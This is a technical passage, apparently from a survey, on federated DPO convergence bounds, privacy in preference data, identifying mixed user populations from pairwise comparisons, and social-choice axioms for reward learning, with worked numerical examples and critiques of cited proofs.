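The bounds limit the average of ‖∇F‖² over R rounds. In the table, Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and O(·) hides constant factors.

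| Setting | Bound on the average squared gradient |
|---|---|
| S of N clients per round | 2Δ/(ηER) + 8Lηζ²/S + 16L²η²Eκ² + 16L²η²E²ζ²/S |
| All N clients | 2Δ/(ηER) + 2Lηζ²/N + 8L²η²Eκ² |
| Models up to q rounds old | 2Δ/(ηER) + O(ηζ² + ηEκ²/S + ηDq) |
| Neighbours only, one local step | 2Δ/(ηR) + 32L²η²ζ²/(1 − ρ²) + 16L²η²κ²/(1 − ρ²) |

The first term in each row is the remaining optimization error, which falls with more rounds, more local steps or larger steps. The terms with ζ² come from batch noise, and averaging over more clients reduces them. The last term in the first row is the noise that each copy accumulates while it trains alone. The terms with κ² represent drift, which grows with E because the copies have more time to diverge.

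In the third row, a client may start from a model that the server has since replaced, for example when a phone goes offline halfway through. The added penalty is proportional to the maximum delay q and to D, a bound on how far the shared model moves in one round. D is of order η²E(ζ² + κ²). In the last row, a slow network has ρ near 1, so dividing by 1 − ρ² increases both the noise and the disagreement.

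If the developer shrinks η in proportion to 1/√R, every term falls at least as fast as 1/√R. Halving the target for the squared gradient then takes about four times as many rounds.

A small squared gradient means that the clients' weighted gradients nearly cancel, so θ is close to a stationary point of F. That point may not be the best policy. When each option is a single action in the same situation and the policy has Jiang's linear form, the DPO loss is convex, so every stationary point is a minimum. When the options are whole drives, the normalizing constants at different junctions don't cancel, so the loss can have stationary points that are not minima. The guarantee also doesn't limit any one client's loss, because large opposing gradients can cancel just as small ones can.

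### Whether the proofs support the bounds

Jiang also claims that, for some family of problems, any algorithm that samples at most S clients and takes at most E local steps leaves an error of at least order Eκ²/S or, in another regime, ζ/√(SR). The first bound conflicts with the upper bounds, whose κ² terms vanish as the step size η shrinks. With E, S and κ² fixed, a small enough η and enough rounds bring the upper bound below the claimed minimum.

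The lower-bound proof uses two equal groups of clients with losses ½(θ − α)² and ½(θ + α)², for which κ² = α². Jiang argues that E local steps displace a copy by about ηEα, which gives a squared error of order (ηEα)²/S. Choosing η proportional to 1/E is meant to give Eκ²/S, but the substitution actually gives κ²/S, and a smaller η lowers the error further. If α = 1 and the server picks one client at random each round for ten local steps, the squared gradient settles at an average of 0.48 with η = 0.1 and 0.005 with η = 0.001. If all clients take part, there is no drift, because both losses have the same curvature and their opposite pulls cancel. The example therefore does not establish a lower bound that holds for every algorithm.

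The upper bounds for FedDPO also have a gap in their proof. The calculation in Jiang's appendix ends with 2κ², a constant that doesn't depend on the step size, but the published bounds replace it with terms that do. Jiang presents the published form as a coarser version that brings out the main trade-offs. With all clients taking part, however, the replacement is 8L²η²Eκ², and the condition η ≤ 1/(8LE) keeps this at or below κ²/(8E), which is always less than 2κ². With partial participation, Jiang also uses the noise term, but this justifies the replacement only if batch noise is very large. For three local steps and five clients, ζ² would have to be more than a hundred times κ².

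The constant arises because the proof squares the difference between each client's gradient and the joint gradient before averaging, so opposite differences can't cancel. Averaging the gradients first would let them cancel, and only the movement of the copies during local training would contribute. A drift term that vanishes with η is therefore plausible, though this proof doesn't give one.

The illustration also shows that such a term should grow faster with E than Jiang's does. For small steps, the squared gradient at the point where the two clients settle is about 0.56η²(E − 1)², so ten times as many local steps raise it roughly a hundredfold. With 1,000 local steps and the largest step size the condition allows, 1/24,000, the squared gradient settles at about 0.00097, while the published bound for full participation tends to about 0.0003. The illustration uses quadratic losses rather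 than DPO losses, but Jiang's lower bound makes the same substitution.

The decentralized proof keeps the cancellation but omits the noise in the clients' average gradient. That noise should add a term of order Lηζ²/N, which leaves the 1/√R rate intact. The dependence on the network is more doubtful. Each round, mixing multiplies the disagreement by up to ρ and the local gradients can add about ηκ, so the disagreement can build up to ηκ/(1 − ρ). Its square contains 1/(1 − ρ)², which is about 59 for five clients in a line, whereas Jiang's factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 4.

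### Five clients with 120 comparisons each

Jiang tested the methods on DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Five clients held 120 comparisons each and trained for 80 rounds. The comparisons came from HH-RLHF and from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which consists of pairs of Reddit replies labelled by their scores. The first three groups of rows show the size of the gradient at the end of training, and the last shows the mean squared distance between the clients' copies of the model and the average copy.

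| What varied | Setting | SHP | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local steps | 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| | 3 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| | 6 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Clients per round | 1 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| | 3 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| | 5 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Maximum delay in rounds | 0 | 0.30 | 0.73–0.77 |
| | 2 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| | 5 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| Network | Complete | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| | Ring | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| | Line | 0.35 | 1.00 |
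| | Star | 0.40 | 1.72 |

More local steps helped throughout. Jiang attributes this to the step size of 0.0001, at which drift is negligible and extra steps mean more optimization per round. On HH-RLHF, more local steps were still better by the end of training at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1, although at 0.1 the gradient was sometimes larger with three local steps than with one. The experiments therefore never reached the point where drift outweighs the benefit of extra steps, so they provide little evidence about the κ² term.

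The experiments also compare runs that did different amounts of training. DPO on the pooled data came last, but it used four comparisons per step, while five federated clients together used twenty. The decentralized ring did best with five local steps per round, compared with three for the federated clients, but its theory covers only one local step per round. All runs used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step, whereas the theorems cover plain gradient steps.

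Jiang reads the participation results as confirming that the error falls in proportion to 1/S, where S is the number of clients per round. On SHP, a straight line in 1/S through the results for one and five clients predicts 0.18 for three, but the measured value was 0.29. On HH-RLHF, three clients did about as well as five. Using more than one client per round clearly helped, but these results don't settle exactly how the error depends on S.

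Disagreement rises with ρ across the complete network, the ring and the line. Jiang finds the results close to the 1/(1 − ρ²) curve, which would make disagreement on the line about three times that on the ring. The measured ratio was nearly nine on SHP and between five and six on HH-RLHF. The 1/(1 − ρ)² formula would give a ratio of about twelve, so both measured ratios fall between the values from the two formulas.

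The star, in which four clients talk only to a hub, had the most disagreement despite a reported ρ of only 0.45. Jiang attributes this to the asymmetry of a small network. But a five-node star cannot have a ρ of 0.45 if its weights are non-negative and meet the theorem's conditions. The hub's weights sum to one and must equal the weights that the outer clients give it, so on average an outer client gives the hub at most a quarter of its weight and keeps the rest. ρ must therefore be at least 0.75. The theorem doesn't cover the star run as reported, so the run isn't evidence for or against it.

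Delay harmed training more than expected from the theory. On HH-RLHF, training stalled with a maximum delay of two rounds, and Jiang describes this as a gap between the model of staleness and practice.

The five clients may not have disagreed at all. Jiang gave each client a different slice of the same dataset and describes the slices as heterogeneous. Different slices produce different gradients, so κ² is positive. But this can happen even if everyone shares the same tastes, because the clients answer different questions and because gradients vary by chance when each client has only 120 pairs. Each label in SHP compares the community scores of two replies, so the voters' disagreements were already missing from the data when Jiang divided it. A single policy could in principle satisfy all five clients, which is impossible for the pair with optima at 1 and −1.

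A follow-up by the same group supports the same conclusion. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026) used the same five-client setup but gave each client some private parameters. On SHP, the policies with private parameters fitted the clients' training comparisons about as accurately as one shared policy did. If the clients had held sharply opposed preferences over the same options, the shared policy should have fitted them much less accurately. A direct test would give two clients identical pairs and reverse a known fraction of one client's answers. On the reversed pairs, no shared policy can match more than half of the two clients' answers.

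### Adding feedback to each client's reward

Federated training with human feedback already had a convergence theory, for rewards instead of pairwise losses. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FedRLHF*, first circulated in 2024, let client k add its user's feedback H_k to a reward R_k⁰ from the environment:

R_k = R_k⁰ + wH_k.

They write λ for the feedback weight w, which has nothing to do with the penalty strength λ used here. Each client improves its policy on its own reward for several steps, and the server averages the changes. The aim is to maximize J, the average expected reward over K clients. After T rounds, the shortfall from the best achievable J is at most

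(L/(μT))·(J* − J_0) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ)·wH_max.

J* is the best value and J_0 is the starting value. G bounds the size of the gradients, σ² bounds their noise, and H_max bounds the feedback.

The first term falls as 1/T, so ten times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. The 1/√R rate for DPO is slower, but the two results bound different quantities, and Fan and colleagues need a much stronger assumption. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, under which a policy far from the best value must have a large gradient. This rules out poor stationary points in advance, and they acknowledge that it is a strong condition for reinforcement learning.

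The last term does not change with training time or the number of clients. Because J already includes the feedback, the guarantee weakens as the developer gives users' wishes more weight, although Fan and colleagues interpret the term as a controlled influence of feedback on convergence. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most ε requires wH_max to be no larger than order με/L, so when ε is small, the feedback can have hardly any influence.

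The middle term shrinks as 1/K, which is right for independent noise, but lasting disagreement doesn't average out that way. In the two-client illustration, training with five hundred copies of each client would converge to the same point as training with one copy of each.

In one experiment, ten MovieLens users each acted as a client, with simulated feedback on film recommendations. Average accuracy at predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78% over five rounds. But the final rank correlations, which measured fit to individual tastes, ranged from 0.06 to 0.61, so the model had barely captured at least one user's order of preference.

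### Keeping part of the model private

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* observes that federated methods typically impose one reward model and average out conflicting preferences. Several methods avoid this by sharing only part of the model. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which represents a change to a large weight matrix as the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, thin matrices of width 8 contain 12,288 numbers in total, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix.

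*FedPDPO* (Zhu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) freezes the main model and shares only the adapter. Each client keeps a private output layer, a private reward function and a small private module that blends shared and local features. The client's loss is the DPO loss with an extra margin from the private reward. The method rescales this margin to match the size of the ordinary DPO margin. Clients alternate between training the private parts and training the adapter.

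A preliminary test in the FedPDPO paper shows that average accuracy can hide large losses for individual clients. DPO's average accuracy was 87.2% when data on code vulnerabilities was spread evenly over eleven clients, and 80.3% when the split was uneven. One client fell from 93% to 65% and another from 80% to 60%, while two clients gained. The paper reports that FedPDPO improves average accuracy by up to 4.8%.

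Sharing adapters saves communication but introduces its own distortion, because the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not the average of the products. For example, suppose one client has A = B = 1 and another has A = B = −1. Both adapters make the same change, BA = 1, but the averaged adapter has A = B = 0 and makes no change. Such an extreme case is unlikely in practice because clients start each round from the same adapter, but the mismatch grows as their adapters diverge.

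Jiang and Sarkar do the opposite: their clients share the full base model and never send their adapters, so the method requires as much communication as ordinary FedDPO. In the bound for partial participation, κ² is replaced by κ_eff², the diversity that remains after each client has fitted its best adapter. The bound also has a new error term for adapters that haven't finished training. Jiang and Sarkar call the κ² term irreducible at a fixed step size. Their proof builds on Jiang's published bound, so it has the same gap described above.

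The residual is not always smaller than κ². Jiang and Sarkar prove that it is smaller when the clients' adapters change the model in similar directions and some further conditions hold. Otherwise, they say, developers have to measure it. In their SHP run, the measured diversity fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200 by round 70, which they note partly reflects training progress. Gradients shrink in any model that learns to fit its data, so without the same measurement for ordinary FedDPO, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the adapters.

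Keeping part of the model private to each client also changes the problem, because each client ends up with its own policy. That suits route suggestions on separate phones but doesn't help where one policy must serve everybody. When the client is a hospital, its private adapter still merges the preferences of all its doctors.

### Local data and privacy

Keeping comparisons on a device reduces what others can see, but the updates it sends are computed from those comparisons and can reveal them. Suppose a driver's phone holds one comparison, takes one step and uploads the result. By the gradient formula, the change in θ points along ∇log π(x⁺) − ∇log π(x⁻). A server that knows which two routes the phone displayed can compute this direction for both possible answers and see which one matches the upload. Larger batches and more local steps make the answers harder to infer, but they place no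 limit on what an observer could learn. Fan and colleagues therefore say that applications needing formal guarantees would have to add a measure such as differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A randomized procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set A of possible outputs,

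P(M(data) in A) ≤ e^ε · P(M(other data) in A) + δ.

A small ε means the output would have been almost as likely without that record. In federated training, clients or the server can achieve this by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise.

Suppose phones report choices directly, and each protects its driver's privacy by sending the true choice with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε = 1 the report is true 73% of the time, and a win rate of 54% appears as 51.8%. A developer who knows the flipping probability can correct for it, but needs nearly five times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. All win rates shrink toward one half by the same factor, so the Borda ranking can still be recovered with enough data. The protection is weaker for drivers who answer often, since twenty reports at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 20, which is hardly any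 protection.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, from 2026, describes another approach, which learns a preference model from the private comparisons under differential privacy and uses it to generate artificial ones. Developers could then pool the artificial data and train in one place, with no client drift. But the method builds on the Bradley–Terry model, and if one such model represents users who disagree, the artificial comparisons will reflect a compromise between their preferences, as will any model trained on them. The noise added for privacy also weakens security, since it makes a manipulated update harder to tell from an honest one.

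## What comparisons reveal about a mixed population

Collecting more answers can make up for noise added to protect privacy, but it can't always make up for missing user labels. Theorists call this an identification problem. A kind of data identifies a quantity, such as the ranking of options by average utility, if populations that differ in that quantity always produce different data in the long run.

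### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose all users have β = 10 and choose between options a and b.

| Population | Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Chance of picking a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1 | 0 | 99.995% |
| | 80% | 0 | 0.2 | 11.9% |
| Second | 100% | 0 | 0.087 | 29.5% |

In the first population, a wins 0.2 × 0.99995 + 0.8 × 0.119, or about 29.5% of comparisons. The second population has the same win rate, apart from a small difference due to rounding 0.087. Yet a has the higher average utility in the first population (0.20 against 0.16), while b has the higher average in the second. If each user answers once, without a label, the developer cannot tell from the answers which option has the higher average utility. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to prove that every method must lose some average utility in the worst case.

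Comparing more options does not remove the problem. Shirali and colleagues construct populations in which every pair splits evenly, although one option, which can be any of them, has the highest average utility. In a simpler argument, they take any population, multiply everyone's utilities by 100, and add indifferent users until the original ones make up 1% of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but 99% of the answers become coin flips, so every win rate lies within half a percentage point of 50%. Further dilution can make any fixed number of comparisons insufficient. This argument needs utilities without an upper limit, but the example with a and b shows that keeping them between 0 and 1 isn't enough to identify the ranking.

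### Assumptions that restore the average

The developer can instead assume more about users. One common assumption is that utility is linear, u(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of measurable features of option x and w is a list of weights that differs between users.

If routes could mix motorway and back roads, and each driver's utility changed in proportion to the mix, the assistant could ask the drivers with β = 4 to compare two routes that differ less than a pure motorway route and a pure back-road route do.

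| Difference between the two routes | Win rate of the route with more motorway |
|---|---|
| Full | 53.6% |
| Half | 48.6% |
| One tenth | 49.0% |

Average utility favours the back roads, and the closer comparisons give the correct ranking. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, so the win rate is about ½ plus β/4 times the average utility gap, and preferences count in proportion to their strength. If utilities are linear, single unlabelled answers can therefore identify the direction of the average utility, provided that the options include pairs that differ only slightly in every direction. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) traces a condition of this kind to earlier work in econometrics. The signal is weak, however, and telling 49.0% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 11,000 answers. This result doesn't contradict the impossibility above because,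 without linearity, close comparisons provide no information about distant ones.

A pooled fit doesn't exploit the close pairs in this way. Aouad and colleagues show that, when feature differences follow a normal distribution, it recovers a weighted average of users' w in which decided users count for less than undecided ones. They propose the sign estimator, which replaces the usual loss with

−average of sign(r(x⁺) − r(x⁻)).

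Minimizing this loss means ordering as many compared pairs correctly as possible, regardless of margin. The loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it directly. The researchers replace the sign function with a sigmoid and make it steeper as training proceeds.

The method relies on users' deviations from the average utility gap being symmetric around zero for any two options. Two options with equal average utility then each win half the time. Raising one option's average raises its win rate, so the option with the higher average always wins the majority. Normally distributed weights, a standard assumption in economics, satisfy this condition. With linear utilities and enough variety among the pairs, the estimator recovers the direction of the average w but not its length. Its angular error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) for n comparisons, so halving the error takes eight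 times as much data.

The drivers violate symmetry because commuters deviate from the average gap by 0.6 in the motorway's favour and quiet drivers by 0.9 against it. Given full-length routes, the sign estimator chooses the motorway, as the majority does. Aouad and colleagues motivate their work with a similar case, in which 70% of users slightly prefer a new option and the other 30% strongly dislike it. The pooled fit chooses the new option however strong the dislike. The sign estimator does too, because the option wins at least 51% of comparisons. A developer also can't test for symmetry with single unlabelled answers about a and b, because the second population above satisfies it and the first doesn't, yet their answers look the same.

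The researchers tested the method on 200 language-model personas, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over another for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a linear utility with 2,880 features to each persona and treated the average of these utilities as the truth. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true directions was 63° for the pooled fit and 41° for the sign estimator. The pooled fit put about 13% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with under 8% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that used the personas' identities to sort them into two, three or five types.

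The gains are sizeable even though the researchers did not impose symmetry on the personas, so moderate violations of symmetry may do little harm. But the personas disagreed only mildly, with two of them differing by about ten percentage points on a typical pair. The researchers also made the true utilities linear, which favours a method designed for such utilities.

### Choosing from three options

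A developer who wants to serve groups separately, or to protect the worst-off group, needs the whole distribution of preferences. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that single binary choices do not identify it, even with linear utilities. If half of the users have weights w and the other half have −w, every pair splits 50–50, whatever w is. (All these populations have the same average utility for every option, so the proof leaves the average ranking untouched.)

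Choices among three options can distinguish these populations. The Bradley–Terry model extends to larger sets, where a user picks x with probability e^(βu(x)) divided by the sum of e^(βu(y)) over the set. Suppose half of the users prefer long summaries and the other half prefer short ones equally strongly, with medium summaries exactly midway in utility for both groups. Let c be β times the utility gap between neighbouring lengths.

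| c | Win rate in any pair | Medium picked from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% |

As the two camps grow further apart, fewer people choose the middle option. When people compare only two options, the camps' deviations cancel exactly because the sigmoid is symmetric around one half. The formula for three options lacks that symmetry, so the spread of preferences affects the result.

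The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari, says that choices from three or more options identify the distribution of w under three further conditions:

- Very large weights must be rare enough for the distribution's averages of powers (its moments) to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.
- The options' features must vary freely over a region around zero.
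- Users' weights must be independent of the options shown to them. An app that offers quieter routes to nervous drivers breaks this condition.

It is enough for each user to name one favourite, without ranking the other options. But the result requires linear utilities and a continuous range of options. With only three fixed routes, choices between pairs give three independent frequencies and choices among all three routes give two more. Many different populations can match all five.

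Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, each with one of two exactly opposite personalities. Each user answered once, choosing the phrase that best suited their personality. The researchers then trained several policies with a version of DPO that infers hidden user types. The table shows the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

| Personality | Share | Pairs | Threes | True labels, more data |
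|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite | 30% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third | 40% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Three-way comparisons helped with the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly hurt the third. Accuracy still stayed far below what was possible with the true labels. Part of the gain may come from the extra information in choosing a favourite from three options rather than two.

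### Asking the same user again

Repeated answers quickly distinguish the two populations in the opening example. If fifty users each compare a and b twice, about 8 contradict themselves in the first population and about 21 in the second. Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how much repeated comparisons can reveal about a mixed population in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*

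Let p be a user's probability of picking a. Single answers reveal only the average of p over users. If each user answers d times, the records reveal the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The average utility gap is the average of log(p/(1 − p))/β, which no finite list of powers gives exactly. It does, however, have a series:

log(p/(1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

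Here p^k is the chance that a wins k times in a row, so d comparisons per user are enough to estimate the first d terms. If a wins W of a user's d comparisons, the estimate for that user is (H_W − H_(d−W))/β, where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. The developer then averages these estimates over users.

The omitted terms shrink exponentially with d, so if the average utilities of any two options differ by at least ε, a number of repetitions proportional to log(1/ε) is enough, given enough users. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. A more obvious method estimates each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, clips the estimate to the permitted range, and averages across users. It needs at least on the order of 1/ε² repetitions, because cutting off the overestimates but not the underestimates creates a bias. Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods asks each user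 a random number of questions and gives more weight to the later terms, which fewer users reach. In one set of synthetic tests, it used between 1 and 2.24 answers per user on average.

The logarithm leaves out a constant that depends on β, and this constant is very large for decisive users. In the first population, the users who prefer a choose b about once in 22,000 comparisons. If they valued a at 0.7 instead of 1, they would still choose it 99.9% of the time, but a's average utility would drop to 0.14, below b's 0.16. The two cases can hardly be distinguished with a few repetitions. For the first population, the series estimate favours the wrong option until each user has answered about 1,800 times.

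Asking these users different questions would help them more than repeating the same ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, utility gaps add up, so a developer can measure a large gap as a chain of small ones. If the app had options at steps of 0.25 between a and b, these users would pick the better neighbour 92% of the time at each step, and a few dozen answers per step would give a usable estimate. Chidambaram and colleagues note that, with linear utilities, a user's comparisons must be at least as numerous and varied as the features. In the persona study, that would mean at least 2,880 comparisons per person.

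Few datasets come near these numbers. Aiyer and Shao point to an early Chatbot Arena dataset with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Their theory also assumes that each repeated answer is a fresh judgement.

### Correcting the loss for disagreement

With only two answers per user, a developer can still reduce the error of a pooled fit. Let z be β times a user's utility gap between x and y, and let z̄ be its average over users. DPO and RLHF treat the win rate as σ(z̄), when it is really the average of σ(z). A Taylor expansion gives Shirali and colleagues the leading part of the difference:

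win rate ≈ σ(z̄) + ½σ″(z̄) · Var(z).

The second derivative σ″ is positive when z̄ is below zero and negative when it is above, so disagreement helps the option with the lower average. For the motorway against the back roads, z̄ is −0.4 and the variance is 8.64. Ignoring the variance gives the motorway a win rate of 40%, including it gives 61%, and the true rate is 54%. The correction correctly raises the prediction above one half but overshoots, because the drivers disagree too sharply for a two-term expansion to be accurate.

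First-order corrected DPO puts this expression into the loss, with the policy's own margin m in place of z̄:

−log( σ(m) + (α/2) · σ″(m) · V ).

Here V is an estimate of the variance and α is the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has α = 0. The expansion suggests α = 1, but larger values worked better in the researchers' experiments.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator of the usual kind, which minimizes a sum of losses over single comparisons, can learn V from anonymous data. Pairs of answers from the same person are enough for an approximation, and the two answers can concern different questions. The developer trains a model to predict both answers jointly, then gives it the same question twice. This yields J, the chance that one user would pick x both times. If P is the win rate,

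V ≈ (J − P²)/σ′(z̄)².

For the drivers this gives 3.1 instead of 8.64, because the sigmoid compresses strong preferences. At the true z̄, the corrected prediction is 47%, about halfway between the uncorrected 40% and the true 54%. Two answers per user therefore improve the prediction but don't guarantee the right ranking.

### An answer from every type of user

Suppose the developer can obtain, for every pair, one answer from each of K equally common types of user. Since σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t, when all K agree, the odds that they chose x rather than y are e^(z₁ + … + z_K). The chance that a unanimous vote goes to x is therefore σ(K z̄), which depends on the individual zᵢ only through their average z̄. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a DPO loss that multiplies the margin by K and skips every pair with a split vote. The loss is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimizing it gives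 the policy that is best for average utility.

It is also very wasteful. If the drivers are represented by five types, three for commuters and two for quiet drivers, then when all five agree, they choose the back roads 88% of the time, so the loss gets the ranking right. But they agree on only about one comparison in 540, so each usable pair requires about 2,700 answers.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent direct loss must ignore split votes, so no such loss can avoid this waste. A direct loss is one that depends on the options only through the trained and reference policies. The ratio between the probabilities of the two unanimous outcomes determines the average gap. The frequencies of different split votes can change while that ratio stays the same, so a loss that responded to them would give the wrong answer for some population.

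The theorem covers only direct losses. A developer who knows the types can fit a separate reward model to each type, average the models, and train the policy on the result. This method uses every answer, but it requires training and storing several models.

Even complete records of users' choices can't determine the level of each user's utilities. Shirali and colleagues show that this restricts how a developer can combine utilities across users. If an option's score depends only on users' utilities for that option, then under mild conditions only a weighted sum gives a ranking that doesn't change with the levels. Ranking options by the lowest utility any user gets from them requires a zero point for each user, which comparisons can't provide.

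### Which extra data to collect

Labels that link each user's answers are the most useful addition when users answer more than once. Both the variance correction and the fitting of separate types depend on them, and they are often easy to collect because many apps already identify their users. If every user answers only once, the labels help only if they also record a group whose members want similar things.

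Once answers are linked, a developer should usually use extra questions to compare new pairs, especially close ones, because these show how strong a preference is. Repeating the exact same question is better kept for a small sample of users, to measure how much of the disagreement is noise. Repetition requires no assumptions about how utilities for different options are related, but it becomes impractical when users are decisive.

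Longer rankings make the most sense where privacy rules forbid linking answers from the same person. A hospital that can't record which doctor gave an answer can still ask each doctor to rank three treatment plans instead of two. How much it learns depends on how close the doctors' utilities are to linear in features the hospital can measure. The one experiment described above suggests a modest gain.

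## Which voting requirements a learned reward can satisfy

A developer can learn more about what each user wants from better records, but still has to combine those wishes into one score. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, judge rules for combining preferences by axioms, which are requirements that a rule should meet regardless of what the voters prefer.

### Arrow's theorem and reward learning

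The best-known result about such axioms is a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. A finite group of voters each rank the same three or more options, possibly with ties, and a rule turns every possible combination of their rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks x above y, the collective ranking does too.
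- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences always prevail in the collective ranking.

Arrow's theorem applies directly to any method that turns win rates into scores, provided users always pick the option they rank higher, because their rankings then determine the win rates. A pooled fit has no dictator. It also satisfies Pareto optimality if it can give each option any score and the developer draws the two options in each pair independently. When everyone prefers x to y, x wins at least as often as y against any third option and also beats y, so x has the higher Borda score. The pooled fit must therefore violate independence. In the earlier 60/40 example, B finished above A. If the 40% who preferred B to A had ranked C last instead of second, A would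 have won, even though everyone's order of A and B would have been the same.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to other kinds of reward learning. Its voters submit only rankings, whereas a Bradley–Terry user's choice frequencies also show how strong each preference is. A developer could then rank options by average utility, which satisfies Pareto optimality, has no dictator, and compares x with y using only users' utilities for x and y. But this requires utilities that are comparable across users and, as the previous section showed, more data than single unlabelled answers.

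A policy can also randomize, for example by picking a user at random and following that user's ranking. No user is then a fixed dictator, every outcome respects unanimous preferences, and the probability that x ranks above y is the share of users who prefer x to y. The next section covers maximal lotteries, which use randomness differently.

Finally, a reward model can produce only some functions of an option's features. This can make aggregation easier. If options differ in one feature and every user's utility is linear in it, only two strict rankings are possible, and majorities never form a cycle. But the restriction can also make the aggregation rule violate Pareto optimality. For similar reasons, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* against applying voting theorems directly to RLHF.

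### Linear social choice

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study a simple model of this restriction, which they call linear social choice. Users have linear utilities w · φ(x), as in the previous section, and the learned reward has the same form, θ · φ(x). Each user ranks all the options, and the developer looks for a θ whose ranking represents the users' rankings well. A ranking is feasible if some θ produces it without ties. With two features and ten options, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible.

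Ge and colleagues examine Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The second axiom requires the rule to output the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, provided that such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it. No such ranking exists when majorities form a cycle.

They prove that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss can violate both axioms. A version of their example with round numbers has three options and two groups.

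| Option | Features | Utility for 60% of users, w = (1, 1) | Utility for 40% of users, w = (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The groups rank the options in opposite orders, so each of the three pairs splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores are 0.54 for a, 0.27 for b and 0 for c. They correspond to θ = (0.27, 0), which gives the second feature no weight, even though the majority values it as much as the first.

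Adding a near-copy of each option, with a′ at (1.98, 1), b′ at (0.98, 1) and c′ at (−0.02, 0.04), hardly changes the fit because the copies are so close to the originals. The new θ is about (0.25, 0.05), which scores c′ about 0.003 below c. The resulting ranking violates Pareto optimality, because both groups prefer c′ to c by 0.02. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the 60% group's ranking is feasible and agrees with the majority on every pair.

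Ge and colleagues prove the result for any loss that is convex and never decreases as the rejected option's score rises relative to the chosen option's, provided that some scores give a lower loss than a tie. This includes the hinge and exponential losses. In their setting, users supply complete rankings and every pair counts equally, so collecting more answers about the same options would not help.

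Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of θ. When users disagree, large score differences on disputed pairs increase the loss, which keeps θ small. The fit puts its limited weight where it reduces the loss most, on common comparisons and on options that lie far apart. Because c and c′ are so close, ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same failure can occur with only one user if the developer fixes the length of θ directly.

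### More flexible models and more even data

Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two, and suitably bounded parameters. Their construction for polynomials places the options so that a linear reward already achieves the lowest loss that any scores could achieve. Extra flexibility then cannot lower the loss, and a suitably placed near-copy produces the violation. The number of options needed rises with the degree of the polynomial, from 8 for degree two to 112 for degree ten. The theorem therefore concerns models with too little capacity for their options, and a sufficiently flexible model could score any particular finite set correctly.

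The other remedy is to change the comparisons. A linear user's choice between two options depends only on the difference between the two feature vectors. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if these differences cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and if at least two users have different directions of preference. Each user's contribution to the loss then depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the user's weights. If θ went against a direction that everyone likes, rotating it toward that direction would bring it closer to every user's weights and reduce everyone's loss, so θ couldn't be optimal.

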